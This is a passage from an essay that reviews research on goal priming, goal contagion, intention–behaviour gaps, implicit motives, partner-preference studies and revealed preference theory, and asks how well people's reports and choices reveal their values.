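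Neither pattern is decisive, because independent teams may have preregistered more often and recruited more people. Mac Giolla and colleagues also ran their search in 2020 and used only one main database, so they may have missed some replications. But the conclusion would change only if they had missed many successful ones.

### Why the averages disagree

A meta-analysis can only average the results researchers make available. The original studies in the review by Mac Giolla and colleagues had 63 participants on average. With two equal groups, a study of that size reaches significance only if the observed effect is about d = 0.5 or larger. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published studies will show effects at least that large whether the true effect is small, moderate or zero.

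For example, suppose that 200 teams each run a study of this size on a prime that does nothing. About five will get a significant result in the predicted direction by chance, with an average d of about 0.6. If journals publish those five and five others whose average is close to zero, the ten published studies will average about 0.3, close to what Weingarten and colleagues found, even though the prime has no effect.

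This example requires 190 unpublished studies, but fewer would be needed if researchers got lucky results more often than one time in forty. They can do this by measuring several outcomes and reporting only the one that worked, or by adding participants until the result becomes significant. Mac Giolla and colleagues mention a 2021 exchange between Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of priming research, and Ap Dijksterhuis, who had reported that people did better on a trivia test after being asked to think about professors. The exchange suggests that many priming effects fail to replicate because the original researchers used practices like these, such as leaving out studies that didn't work.

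Both meta-analyses tried to correct for missing results, and their average effects remained. Such corrections rely on assumptions about which results are missing and why. For example, a correction based on the assumption that small studies with small effects are the most likely to go unpublished might not account for researchers trying several analyses of the same data. Without knowing how common each practice was, nobody can tell which correction to trust.

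Close replications avoid most of this problem, especially when the researchers commit in advance to publishing the result. But replicators don't pick findings at random, and the independent teams may have chosen ones they already doubted. They tested only 35 different findings, while Dai and colleagues drew on ten times as many studies. Most of the 35 could be false while some other priming effects are real.

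Still, when the two kinds of evidence conflict, the close replications seem the better guide. A biased literature can show an average effect of 0.33 even when there is no real effect. If the real effects did average 0.33, the independent teams would have found an average of almost exactly zero only if, nearly every time, they had chosen badly what to replicate, run their experiments badly, or run them in the wrong conditions.

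### The reply that priming depends on context

Defenders of priming have argued that its effects are subtle and depend on the participants and the setting, so a replication can copy every step of the original study and still fail to recreate its psychological conditions. For example, a word that suggested ambition to students in New York in the 1990s might suggest arrogance to students elsewhere. In that case, a failed replication would show the limits of the effect without showing that the original result was false.

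This is a reasonable reply to any one failure, and it fits the theory. If a prime works only on people who value the goal, a study of people who don't care about it should find no effect. Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack, two psychologists who defended the original research, similarly said that a replication could be "technically direct" but still fail to recreate the original conditions.

It is less convincing as a reply to 52 failures. Mac Giolla and colleagues note that more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications, and all of them would have had to miss the right conditions. If only some had found the right conditions, the effect sizes should have varied across replications. But they varied no more than would be expected by chance if the true effect were the same in every experiment. Defenders could respond by predicting where and for whom a prime should work, and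 having an independent team test the prediction.

The reply also gives less reason to worry about verbal reports. Engeser and Baumann observe that if the experiments are right, words should be influencing people constantly in daily life. But if a prime works only with certain words, certain participants and perhaps certain experimenters, it probably doesn't distort many answers to ordinary questions about what people want. Everyday cues, such as a rival's promotion or a row of shop windows, may be stronger than a word puzzle, but researchers would have to test their influence directly.

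### If goal priming fails

The argument from priming to unreliable reports rests on two claims, that incidental cues activate goals that change what people do, and that people don't report these goals. If both are true, people's reports leave out some of what they are pursuing. But if the primes in these experiments did nothing, the first claim loses its support and the evidence for the second has to be interpreted differently. For example, students who had searched a puzzle for words about helping reported no more desire to help than other students did. Bar-Anan and colleagues take this to mean that the students failed to notice a goal they had, but if the puzzle never gave them that goal, their reports were accurate.

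The replication failures also weaken two of Muehlhauser and Helm's claims. Their claim that many motives operate unconsciously would need other evidence. Their claim that people misidentify the causes of their moral judgments draws on findings about smells and cleanliness, in which an incidental cue is also supposed to change a judgment. Those particular findings may or may not hold up, but they belong to a type of research that has replicated badly.

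Other doubts about self-knowledge don't depend on priming. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave the wrong reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, and participants in other studies praised a face or a chatbot answer they had just rejected, though nobody had primed either group. Gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other because researchers asked about their preferences in two different ways. An annotator may likewise favour longer answers without knowing it, even if word puzzles can't activate goals.

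Experiments without primes also provide evidence of unreported motives. Bar-Anan and colleagues mention studies in which people favoured job candidates of a particular race or gender and gave a different reason for their choice. In a 1983 experiment, men chose an activity that put them near an attractive woman only when they could attribute the choice to another feature of the activity.

These people may have known what they wanted. The men in the 1983 experiment were apparently afraid of rejection, and having another explanation for their choice let them hide their motive. Someone who hides a motive might admit it in an anonymous survey, but anonymity won't help someone who hasn't noticed the motive. In that case, a researcher would have to vary the options, for example by moving the woman to the other activity, and see whether the person then chooses that activity.

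## Goals picked up from other people

In goal contagion, a person infers a goal from someone else's behaviour and then pursues it without deciding to. The men in Bar-Anan and colleagues' romance studies read a story that implied the goal without naming it.

Suppose a man notices that a colleague brings a home-cooked lunch to work every day. Without much thought, he infers that she wants to be healthy, and that afternoon he takes the stairs instead of the lift. He has caught her goal but pursues it in his own way. If he had started bringing home-cooked lunches without noticing, he might only have been copying her actions, which psychologists call mimicry. If he had taken the stairs because he saw the word "healthy" on a poster, that would be goal priming, because the word names the goal. And if he had decided to follow her example, he would be imitating her deliberately and could say so.

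He could also be wrong about her. If she cooks at home to save money, he has caught a goal she never had.

### A summer job on a farm

Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004), in *Goal Contagion*, reported six studies of the idea. In the first, 83 Dutch students had 30 seconds to read five sentences about Johan, who has finished his exams and will soon go on a car trip with friends. Before the trip, he spends a month either working on a farm in his village or volunteering at a community centre, depending on the version. Neither version mentions money, but when the researchers asked other students what Johan was trying to do, 18 of the 20 who had read the farm version said he wanted to earn money, compared with 1 of the 19 who had read the volunteering version.

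A message on the screen then told participants that they had one more task, clicking on boxes with a mouse. If enough time was left afterwards, they could earn money in a final task, so anyone who wanted the money had a reason to hurry. The researchers timed how long participants took to dismiss the message and click on the boxes. Later, in what looked like a separate study, participants said whether they had enough money for daily life.

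| Enough money? | Story | Seconds to dismiss the message | Seconds on the clicking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Farm | 8.1 | 111 |
| No | Community centre | 11.2 | 122 |
| Yes | Farm | 10.7 | 120 |
| Yes | Community centre | 10.2 | 120 |

The farm story seemed to affect only the students who were short of money. Aarts and colleagues take this as a sign that the story activated a goal, since people pursue a goal harder when they value the outcome more. The statistical support is modest. Across all participants, neither measure differed significantly between the stories. The story's effect on the message depended significantly on students' need for money (p of about 0.03), but its effect on the clicking fell just short of doing so (p of about 0.07).

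Other studies used the story about the pub, in which a man called Bas walks a woman home and asks to come in. Male students read this or a neutral version, then gave feedback on a dull computer task that a student had supposedly designed. Those who had read the romantic version wrote more and spent longer on their feedback when the designer was called Ellen, but not when he was called Edwin. In a further study, men who spent five minutes drawing figures before giving their feedback still showed the effect, although an idea that the story had merely brought to mind should have faded by then.

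Aarts and colleagues interpret the extra help as a way of pursuing casual sex. In a pilot study, men thought a male student who gave a woman more suggestions had a better chance of going out with her. But the researchers had stressed that Ellen was not in the laboratory, so long comments on a clicking task would have been an odd way to pursue her.

Disapproval seemed to stop men from taking on another person's goal. In another version of the story, Bas talks about the upcoming birth of his child before he asks to come in. Men who read this version helped the female student no more than the control group did. They apparently still inferred his goal, since men in a separate study recognized it about as readily as in the original.

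### Correcting the average for missing studies

*Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?* (Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2021) combined 48 effects from experiments with a total of 4,751 participants. The average effect was g = 0.30 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.40), where g is the effect size d with a slight correction for small samples.

But the 35 effects from conventionally published studies averaged 0.42, while the other 13, from unpublished studies and registered reports, averaged −0.01. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data, so a disappointing result shouldn't prevent publication.

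The team used a selection model to estimate the average effect without this bias. The model assumes that significant results are more likely to appear than non-significant ones. It estimates how much more likely from the results that did appear, then gives the non-significant ones extra weight to make up for the missing ones.

For example, if ten significant studies average 0.6 and five non-significant ones average 0.1, the plain average is 0.43. If non-significant studies were only a quarter as likely to be published as significant ones, the five published would represent twenty, and the average would fall to 0.27. An actual selection model is less direct because it estimates the effect and the chances of publication together.

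For goal contagion, the model reduced the average effect to 0.15, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.32, so there may be no effect or one as large as the uncorrected average. Other corrections gave estimates from −0.12 to 0.33. If 0.15 is right, the average person who observes the behaviour would score higher than about 56% of the control group. Brohmer and colleagues calculate that a study would need at least 1,102 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

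They also looked for conditions that strengthen contagion, such as a goal that more people share or a video instead of a text. None made a clear difference. The effect seemed slightly larger when the control story implied the opposite goal, but this pattern disappeared once they accounted for whether each study had been published in the usual way.

The meta-analysis also has weaknesses. Two trained raters often disagreed about which results to extract, although either rater's choices led to the same overall conclusion. The unpublished effects came from the team's own laboratory, and some involved goals that the published studies had not used, such as physical activity. The gap between 0.42 and −0.01 might therefore reflect differences in the experiments as well as publication bias.

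### Larger studies

The most informative of the larger studies measure separately whether people infer a goal and whether they pursue it. In *When your goals inspire my goals*, Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments with 840 students in total, using a new version of the money story in which a student plans either to work in a supermarket or to volunteer as an intern. In the first experiment, 84% of those who read about the supermarket said the student was trying to earn money, compared with 9% of those who read about the internship. But the story made no difference to how hard participants themselves tried to earn money, even among those who valued money more.

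The participants had clearly understood what the student in the story wanted. A defender of goal contagion could still reply that the theory requires people to infer the goal automatically, and that the story may not have prompted them to do so, since Corcoran and colleagues found no evidence of automatic inference on their implicit measures. According to *Transparency and Open Science Statement* (Brohmer, 2023), two of the three experiments, including the one that measured pursuit, were part of a registered report.

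Brohmer, Fauler and colleagues (2019), in *Inspired to Lend a Hand?*, tested whether seeing someone help makes people more helpful. In three studies with 126, 162 and 371 participants, people read about or watched everyday acts of help, such as picking up dropped folders, and later had a chance to help someone in a different way. The combined effect was equivalent to zero. People who generally cared more about others' interests were no more likely to pick up the goal of helping.

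In *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion*, Wessler and Hansen (2017) had women read about a student named Anita, who spent her time studying in one version and socializing in the other. The participants then rearranged letters into as many words as they could, a task that was presented as a test of academic ability. In an online study of 221 students, those who read about the studious Anita found slightly fewer words than those who read about the sociable one, so there was no sign that they had adopted her academic goal.

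In a second study, with 220 students recruited at the University of Salzburg, the story again had no overall effect, but the results depended on where Anita studied. When she attended their own university, participants found 15.3 words after the studious version and 13.3 after the sociable one. When she attended the University of Vienna, they found 13.9 and 15.2. Wessler and Hansen conclude that people pick up goals from those they feel close to. But neither difference was significant by itself, and the contrast between the universities arises partly because participants found fewer words after reading about a studious stranger in Vienna, which the theory doesn't obviously predict.

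These results overlap with the meta-analysis, which drew on the same laboratory's work, so the two aren't fully independent evidence. Still, people evidently can read a short story and recognize what the character wants without changing their own behavior. That fits the wider record of failed replications in priming research.

### Naming a caught goal

If goal contagion does happen, people might still be able to name the goals they catch. Aarts and colleagues argue that the process runs outside awareness, and none of their participants connected the story with the task that followed. But they asked participants about something narrower than the goal. In the money study, they asked whether participants had intended to work quickly on the clicking task. In the study with the five-minute delay, they asked men whether they had aimed to help the student and how important helping was to them. The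 answers were much the same whichever story people had read, and were only weakly related to how fast they worked or how much they helped.

Those questions don't show whether participants knew they wanted money or romance, though many probably did. In the money study, 53 of the 83 students said they didn't have enough money, and the farm story seemed to affect only those students. In another study, men had a second and a half to say whether they wanted to do various things, including making a pass at someone and making love to someone. They said yes to those two 89% of the time after the neutral story and 92% of the time after the romantic one. There was little room for the figure to rise, but most of these men already had the desire and could report it. So a survey could have accurately recorded what these people wanted, even if they couldn't have explained why they hurried or wrote long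 comments.

People can also suspect an influence that researchers can't find. In Wessler and Hansen's first pilot study, participants read one of two stories about Anita and then sorted words into academic and social ones. Afterwards, 23 of 67 suspected that the story had affected their sorting. Sorting did not differ significantly between the two stories, with or without those 23 people in the analysis.

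### Whether a caught goal is one's own

Even a person who can name a caught goal might wonder whether it is really hers. Someone trying to learn her values might want to ignore such a goal, for the following reasons:

1. A goal is a person's own only if she arrived at it independently.
2. Someone who catches a goal takes it from another person without deciding to.
3. So a caught goal is not her own, and her report of it is no evidence of what she values.

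One example is a student who reads about Johan and a few minutes later hurries through a task for the chance to earn a little money. Another is a woman who has wanted to be a nurse for as long as she can remember. Her mother was a nurse and talked about her patients at dinner, and the daughter never deliberately chose the ambition.

The argument treats the two alike, which seems wrong about the nurse. She may have done the work for twenty years and turned down better-paid jobs, and she may think of it as one of the best things in her life. Disqualifying values because of their social origin would also leave very few. People learn honesty, a religion or a love of music from parents and friends, often before they are old enough to choose. Even someone who deliberately chooses her values needs standards to choose by, and she presumably learned some of those from other people too.

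A goal can therefore be someone's own even if they picked it up from another person. A better test than independence is whether they would stand by the goal after learning where it came from. The nurse knows she got hers from her mother, and she is glad of it. If someone tells the student that he hurried because he had read about Johan, he may laugh and slow down, in which case his hurry was a poor guide to what he values. But if he is behind on his rent, he may say he needs the money anyway and the story only reminded him. The results from Aarts and colleagues, if they hold up, fit this second explanation fairly well. The farm story affected students who already needed money, and men didn't pursue Bas's goal when the story gave them a reason to disapprove of it.

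A goal can also last for decades without passing this test. Another nurse might realize at forty that she only ever wanted her mother's approval and has never liked the work. Until then, she would have sincerely said that she wanted to be a nurse, but she rejects that goal once she understands where it came from.

A harder case is someone whose parents shaped her judgment as well as her ambition. If they punished doubt and kept her away from anyone who lived differently, she may endorse the ambition no matter how long she thinks about it. Her endorsement is then weaker evidence than the first nurse's, because her parents kept her from questioning the ambition. It would not be weakened in this way if they had taught her the same ambition but left her free to reject it.

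The experiments bear mainly on cases like the student's. Aarts and colleagues waited at most five minutes before measuring whether participants pursued the goal, and didn't check on another day whether it had lasted. The later studies that failed to find contagion give reason to doubt that a short story or video changes what people do next, but they don't test whether children take on ambitions over years of watching their parents, hearing praise and practising. Asking again a week later might show that the student no longer cares about the money, but it wouldn't distinguish the nurse who loves her work from the one who will reject it at forty.

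## Stated goals and the goals people act on

A woman tells her sister on Monday that she wants to lose weight. On Thursday, she eats chocolate cake at a colleague's leaving party. She meant what she said, and she ate the cake by choice.

People often sincerely report one goal and then act in a way that serves another. For example, a woman might say on Monday that she wants to diet, then break the diet one afternoon. She may have forgotten the diet, found nothing else to eat, lost control of herself, or wanted something else more that afternoon. Or what she said on Monday may have been inaccurate, because she wanted her sister's approval or was mistaken about herself. Each explanation implies something different about what she values.

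### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists have mostly studied this gap by comparing people's intentions with their later behaviour. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) define intentions as instructions people give themselves, such as to spend Monday morning writing. They estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time, and more often when the behaviour is easy.

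Sheeran had earlier combined the results of 422 studies that measured intentions first and behaviour later. The average correlation was 0.53, so intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour, as McDermott (2016) notes. But a correlation doesn't show that the intention caused the behaviour. Someone who has run every Sunday for years will say that she intends to run next Sunday and then do it, but her habit could explain both the intention and the run.

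*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) covers only experiments. In each one, researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. Across 47 such tests, the treatments strengthened intentions by d = 0.66 but changed behaviour by only d = 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but outdid only about 64% of them in behaviour.

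Prestwich et al. (2015) conclude that intentions influence behaviour, but less than the correlations had suggested. The exact figures may not apply to every kind of behaviour, since McDermott points to a later meta-analysis with a contrasting result. A treatment might also change behaviour in some other way, for example by teaching people a skill, in which case intentions explain less of the change.

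However, the intentions in these experiments were new. Sheeran and Webb report that stability over time is the best sign that people will carry out an intention. An intention someone has held for years may be stronger than one a researcher has just encouraged. The dieter's statement would be better evidence if she had told her sister the same thing every month since January.

When researchers sorted people by whether they intended to change their behaviour and whether they then did, most of the mismatches came from people who intended to change but didn't. Far fewer came from people who had no such intention and changed anyway. So a person's report that she has no plans to take up running is a more reliable guide to what she will do than another person's plan to start next week.

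### Six explanations for a slice of cake

The dieter might have taken a plate while deep in conversation and remembered her diet only after finishing the cake. People often forget their intentions, even over very short periods. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. If the dieter forgot, eating the cake is weak evidence that she doesn't hold her stated goal.

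She might also have lacked a good opportunity to keep to her diet. Perhaps she worked through lunch and the cake was the only food at the party, in which case eating it wouldn't show that she prefers it to a salad. Opportunities often depend on earlier steps, such as packing a lunch, and even people with strong intentions don't always take those steps. Sheeran and Webb give the example of people who intend to use condoms but don't make sure they have any. An observer could take the missing step as a sign that the person didn't care, when she may only have planned badly.

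When a woman who says she wants to lose weight eats cake, her self-control may have failed. She may have thought as she picked up the fork that she shouldn't eat it, and regretted it that evening. People tend to set goals when they are calm or full and underestimate how hunger will affect them later. Those who do worse on laboratory tests of self-control are also less successful at carrying out their intentions. If her self-control did fail, her words are better evidence of her values than her behaviour is, because she rejected the choice even while making it. But her regret doesn't prove that she values being thinner. Her family may have taught her to be ashamed of eating, and she might reject that shame if she thought about where it came from.

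People can act against a stated goal without losing self-control, because they have other goals too. Suppose a dieter's colleague has baked a cake and would be hurt if nobody ate it. One slice will hardly affect the dieter's weight, but refusing it could spoil the colleague's afternoon. The dieter could care more about her weight than about politeness in general and still sensibly eat the cake. Her choice shows only which goal she put first when her weight was barely at stake.

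The competing goal could also be pleasure. Sheeran and Webb describe research in which people torn between what they want and what they think they should do find reasons to indulge. The dieter might tell herself she has had a hard week and deserves a treat. That could be a reasonable change of mind or an excuse she will see through tomorrow, and she may not know which at the time.

A wish to look good could have affected either her words or her behaviour. She might have knowingly told her sister something false, which would have sounded the same as a sincere report. She might also have sincerely adopted the goal, but mainly because her family expected it. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions based on social pressure predict behaviour less well than those based on people's own beliefs about the results. But she might equally have eaten the cake because her colleagues were watching and she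 didn't want to seem vain, in which case what she told her sister in private may be the better evidence.

Finally, she might have a mistaken image of herself. She thinks of herself as someone who looks after her health, so she assumes she wants to lose weight, although the prospect has never motivated her to do much. She could keep this image for years by not weighing herself. Sheeran and Webb note that people often avoid checking their progress towards a goal, apparently to keep a favourable view of themselves. Her report would then be wrong about which goals guide her behaviour, but it could still be right about her values if, after facing the facts, she concluded that her health matters and that she has neglected it.

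### Motives in stories and questionnaires

Some psychologists think such mistakes are normal because people have two largely separate sets of motives. McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger (1989), in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?*, distinguish the motives people report from the motives researchers infer from stories those people write. A man might describe himself as ambitious in a questionnaire but write story after story about friendship.

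Participants in these studies look at pictures of social situations and write a story about each. Coders score the stories for signs of a motive, using rules that researchers developed by arousing the motive in experiments and observing how people's stories changed. The three main motives are achievement (pleasure in mastering challenges), affiliation (pleasure in close, friendly relationships) and power (pleasure in having an impact on others).

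McClelland and his colleagues attributed these implicit motives to a system driven by emotion, and the reported ones to a system tied to people's ideas about themselves. If the systems are independent, the two measures should be almost uncorrelated. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, tested this by combining 167 correlations from 56 samples, with 6,151 people in total:

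| Motive | Average correlation, corrected for measurement error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Achievement | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Affiliation | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Power | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.13 means that the two measures share 1.7% of their variation. Whether someone calls himself ambitious therefore barely predicts how much achievement will appear in his stories. The figure for power is lower, perhaps because people deny wanting power when it sounds domineering, but the intervals overlap and the difference could be due to chance.

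An obvious objection is that the stories may be a poor measure. Someone might write about ambition because she has just come from a job interview and about friendship the following week. If so, her stories wouldn't match her questionnaire even if she knew her own motives perfectly. Köllner and Schultheiss tried to correct for unreliable measures with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire)

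The researchers acknowledge that they had little basis for the correction. They filled gaps with averages because many of the studies gave no usable figure. For the stories, the average was 0.86, but it came from agreement between coders who had read the same stories. Such agreement doesn't measure whether a writer would produce a similar story on another day.

Unreliable stories could explain part of the low correlation but probably not most of it. The average correlation was about 0.095 before correction for measurement error, and the average reliability of the questionnaires was 0.75. If the reliability of the stories were only 0.3, the formula would give a corrected correlation of about 0.20, which is still low. The true correlation could be 0.5 only if the reliability of the stories were about 0.05, which would make them almost pure noise.

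Publication bias is harder to assess. Older studies found higher correlations, while in studies from about 2000 onward the correlation was not distinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers, who hoped to replace the slow story method with questionnaires, published mainly the studies in which the two agreed. If so, even 0.13 is too high. But once the theory of two systems became influential, researchers may have had a reason to favour low correlations.

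A low correlation shows that the measures differ, but not which one captures what a person wants. The stories might reflect imagination or recent reading more than motives. Participants in Morris and colleagues' experiments knew quite accurately what had driven the choices of rental homes they had just made, but judging how ambitious one is in general is probably harder.

The theory also gives no reason to prefer the stories to questionnaires as evidence of values, because McClelland and his colleagues placed values and beliefs in the system that questionnaires measure. Suppose the man who calls himself ambitious gets little pleasure from hard tasks and a lot from his friends. He may have chosen the wrong career for his own happiness. Or he may be a medical researcher who finds the work tedious but still thinks, after reflection, that it is the most important thing he could do.

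### Ideal partners and actual ones

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) tested whether the qualities people say they want in a partner predict whom they like. Their study, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, was a registered report covering 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages.

Participants rated how desirable 35 traits, such as "humorous", "ambitious" and "religious", would be in an ideal partner. Those in a relationship also rated their partner on the same traits, while single people rated the person they would most like to be with. Everyone then said how they felt about that person, for example whether they would turn to him or her first with a problem.

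The simplest test is whether people feel more positively about someone whose traits resemble their ideals. They do, but this result is misleading because almost everyone wants a partner who is loyal and not careless, and people who are happy with a partner tend to describe the partner that way. Their descriptions would therefore seem to match even a stranger's ideals. To correct for this, the team subtracted the average rating for each ideal and each trait from each participant's ratings. If a woman wants more humour and less ambition than most people do, the corrected test is whether she is happier with a man who is funnier and less ambitious than most of the people whom participants rated.

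The team also surveyed 1,585 Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Participants stated their ideals in the first survey and rated a real person in the second. Some had found a new partner between the surveys, so that partner could not have influenced their stated ideals. The table shows how strongly a closer match between the ideals and the person predicted positive feelings. A figure of 0.19 means that feelings were 0.19 standard deviations more positive when the match was one standard deviation closer.

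| Group | People | Simple match | Corrected match |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, in a relationship | 5,544 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| International, single | 4,152 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| American, same partner in both surveys | 709 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| American, new partner by second survey | 189 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| American, single in both surveys | 687 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The corrected figure for the whole international sample was 0.19. It fell to 0.11 when the team also accounted for how well the person matched what people generally want. So stated ideals contain a little information about how one person's taste differs from another's.

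The result for people with new partners is encouraging because they hadn't adjusted their ideals to fit someone they were already dating. But with 189 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.4. The result for Americans who stayed single is puzzling, since single people in the international survey showed a clear effect. International participants stated their ideals and rated the person in a single survey, which might have made their answers more consistent. However, people with new partners had months between surveys, as those who stayed single did, and still showed the effect.

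Ideals for individual traits predicted much less. The team tested whether a trait matters more to people who say they want it, using a model of this form:

feelings = a × ideal + b × trait + c × (ideal × trait)

Across the 35 traits, b averaged 0.27 and c averaged 0.04. If humour had these average values, someone with an average ideal for humour would feel 0.27 standard deviations more positive about a partner who was one standard deviation funnier. The increase would be 0.31 for someone whose ideal was one standard deviation higher and 0.23 for someone whose ideal was one standard deviation lower. Humour would therefore matter almost as much to people who had said they cared less about it. The largest c was 0.13, for being religious.

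Eastwick and colleagues also compared what people said was important with what predicted their feelings, which they call stated and revealed preferences. The two rankings were broadly similar, but "a good lover" came twelfth among the stated preferences and first among the revealed ones. Being patient or a good listener ranked higher among the stated preferences than the revealed ones. Both men and women underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, women more than men. Women overestimated the importance of earning potential, while men underestimated it.

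These revealed preferences come from people's ratings of a partner and their reports of how they feel about that partner, not from their choices. The study therefore compares some verbal reports with others, and it doesn't show that people don't know what they want in a partner. Someone may call her partner a good lover because she loves him. Patience could also matter a great deal and still predict little if people had already ruled out anyone who was badly short-tempered, because the differences among those who remained might be too small to affect how much people liked them.

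The results suggest that people's lists of ideals poorly predict whom they will fall for. A man who says he wants an ambitious partner and then falls for someone easygoing may have been mistaken about his tastes, or he may have been right about them but liked her other qualities even more.

### Whether the act is better evidence

Someone might still put more trust in the cake than in the conversation. It cost the dieter nothing to tell her sister that she wanted to lose weight, while the cake set her back a little. The argument would go:

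1. People give up something they want only for something they want more.
2. The dieter gave up a little progress on her diet for the cake.
3. So she wanted the cake more, whatever she had told her sister.

The first step assumes that she had her diet in mind, had a reasonable alternative to eat and wasn't acting against her own judgment. Even if all of this is true, the conclusion is only about what she wanted on Thursday afternoon. Someone who values her health can still prefer one slice of cake to the progress she would make by skipping it.

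Watching her for longer would help rule out some explanations. If she ate cake at every party for a year, she probably didn't forget her diet each time. But repeated behaviour can also become a habit, and intentions predict habitual behaviour less well than other behaviour. Sheeran and Webb describe evidence that experience at first makes an intention more stable, so people are more likely to carry it out. With further practice, familiar surroundings start to trigger the behaviour automatically, and the intention matters less. Observing the dieter for a year would therefore measure her behaviour more reliably, but wouldn't necessarily be a more valid way to learn what she values.

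A more informative test is to remove a possible obstacle and see what she does. One method is to have the dieter make an if-then plan, such as asking for a coffee if someone offers her cake. Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people who made such plans did better than those who only formed an intention, by an average of d = 0.65. The plan mainly helps people notice the right moment and respond without deliberating, and it gives them no new reason to pursue the goal. If the average is roughly right, many people who would otherwise have failed did want what they said they wanted.

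If the dieter makes such a plan and keeps to it easily, her earlier lapse probably came from forgetting or temptation. If she keeps finding exceptions, it becomes more likely that she has a competing goal or a mistaken self-image, although she may only have made a bad plan. Keeping to the plan isn't conclusive either. Sheeran and Webb note that if-then plans work much as habits do, so she might keep asking for coffee for some time after she has stopped caring about her weight.

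## Choices as evidence, alone and combined with reports

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words, because choices have consequences that statements usually lack. For example, someone who rents the wrong apartment has to live in it. Choices are also easy to collect, since an observer can record them without interrupting anyone. And a person who can't say how much rent a shorter commute is worth still makes that trade-off when she signs a lease.

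Choices are an incomplete guide to what people value, so AI developers can't avoid the problems with verbal reports just by watching what people do. Choices can be wrong too, and an observer can't tell from the choices alone which ones are mistakes.

### Defining preference by choice

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists define preferences in terms of choices and stop referring to mental states. To say that a woman prefers tea to coffee would then mean only that she picks tea when she could have either.

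Inferring preferences from choices requires the choices to be consistent. One condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks tea when she could have had coffee won't pick coffee on another occasion when she could have tea. If her choices meet enough conditions like this, an economist can give each option a number so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. The numbers summarize her choices and don't measure pleasure or anything else in her mind.

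According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the proposal was highly influential, but most economists didn't go as far as Samuelson and still tend to think of a preference as a mental ranking that helps explain a choice. But Hausman (2012), who criticizes the idea that preferences are just choices, quotes the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, who wrote in 2008 that "choice" and "utility maximization" are synonyms in the standard approach.

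The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. Osmani describes Sen's best-known example in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*. A guest would like an apple, but she takes nothing because only one is left and she doesn't want to seem greedy. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she chose nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. She likes apples and cares about being polite, so the violation doesn't mean she is confused about what she wants.

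Her choices satisfy the axiom if taking the last apple and taking one of two count as different options, but an observer would have to know that she cares about seeming greedy before treating them as different. If any change in the surroundings could create a new option, no two choices would be inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

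Sen also thought that people sometimes act out of commitment, doing what they think they ought to do even when it makes them worse off. A man might, for example, visit a bad-tempered uncle every Sunday because he thinks someone should. An observer who counted the visits might wrongly conclude that he enjoys them and try to arrange more. The visits do show that he values something other than his own enjoyment.

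Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, argues that newer versions of revealed preference theory escape part of Sen's criticism. He thinks the criticism still applies outside consumer choice and markets, partly because people can't always rank their options. On this view, the theory is better at explaining purchases than choices such as visiting a relative.

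### When choices mislead

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, treat choices as evidence but distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" ones, which represent a person's true interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ. Most of their evidence comes from research on saving and investing in the United States:

| Condition | Why choices can mislead | Example |
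|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | People often keep whatever option they start with | At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after hire if they had to sign up, and 86% to 96% if they had to opt out |
| Complexity | People delay or avoid decisions that are hard to work out | For every ten extra funds in a savings plan, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower |
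| Limited personal experience | People haven't yet learned from the results | New credit card holders paid about four times as much in fees as experienced ones |
| Third-party marketing | Sellers persuade people to choose a worse option | Some funds that track the same share index charge about ten times as much as others |
| Choices over time | People give extra weight to the present | People plan to do something unpleasant but worthwhile, then put it off |

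An economist who looked only at the employees who had to sign up would conclude that most didn't want to join the plan, while one who looked only at those who had to opt out would conclude that nearly all did. The two groups had different defaults but probably similar preferences.

In the case of choices over time, people can contradict themselves even when they choose actively. Suppose a woman gives everything that happens later half the weight of what happens now. An hour of exercise costs her 4 units of effort and brings her 6 units of benefit the next day. When she plans it a week ahead, both the cost and the benefit are in the future:

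½ × (−4) + ½ × 6 = 1

The total is positive, so she books the class. When the day comes, the effort is immediate and counts in full:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

Now the total is negative, so she stays at home. This conflicts with her earlier choice to book the class, and an observer can't tell from her choices alone which of the two reflects her values.

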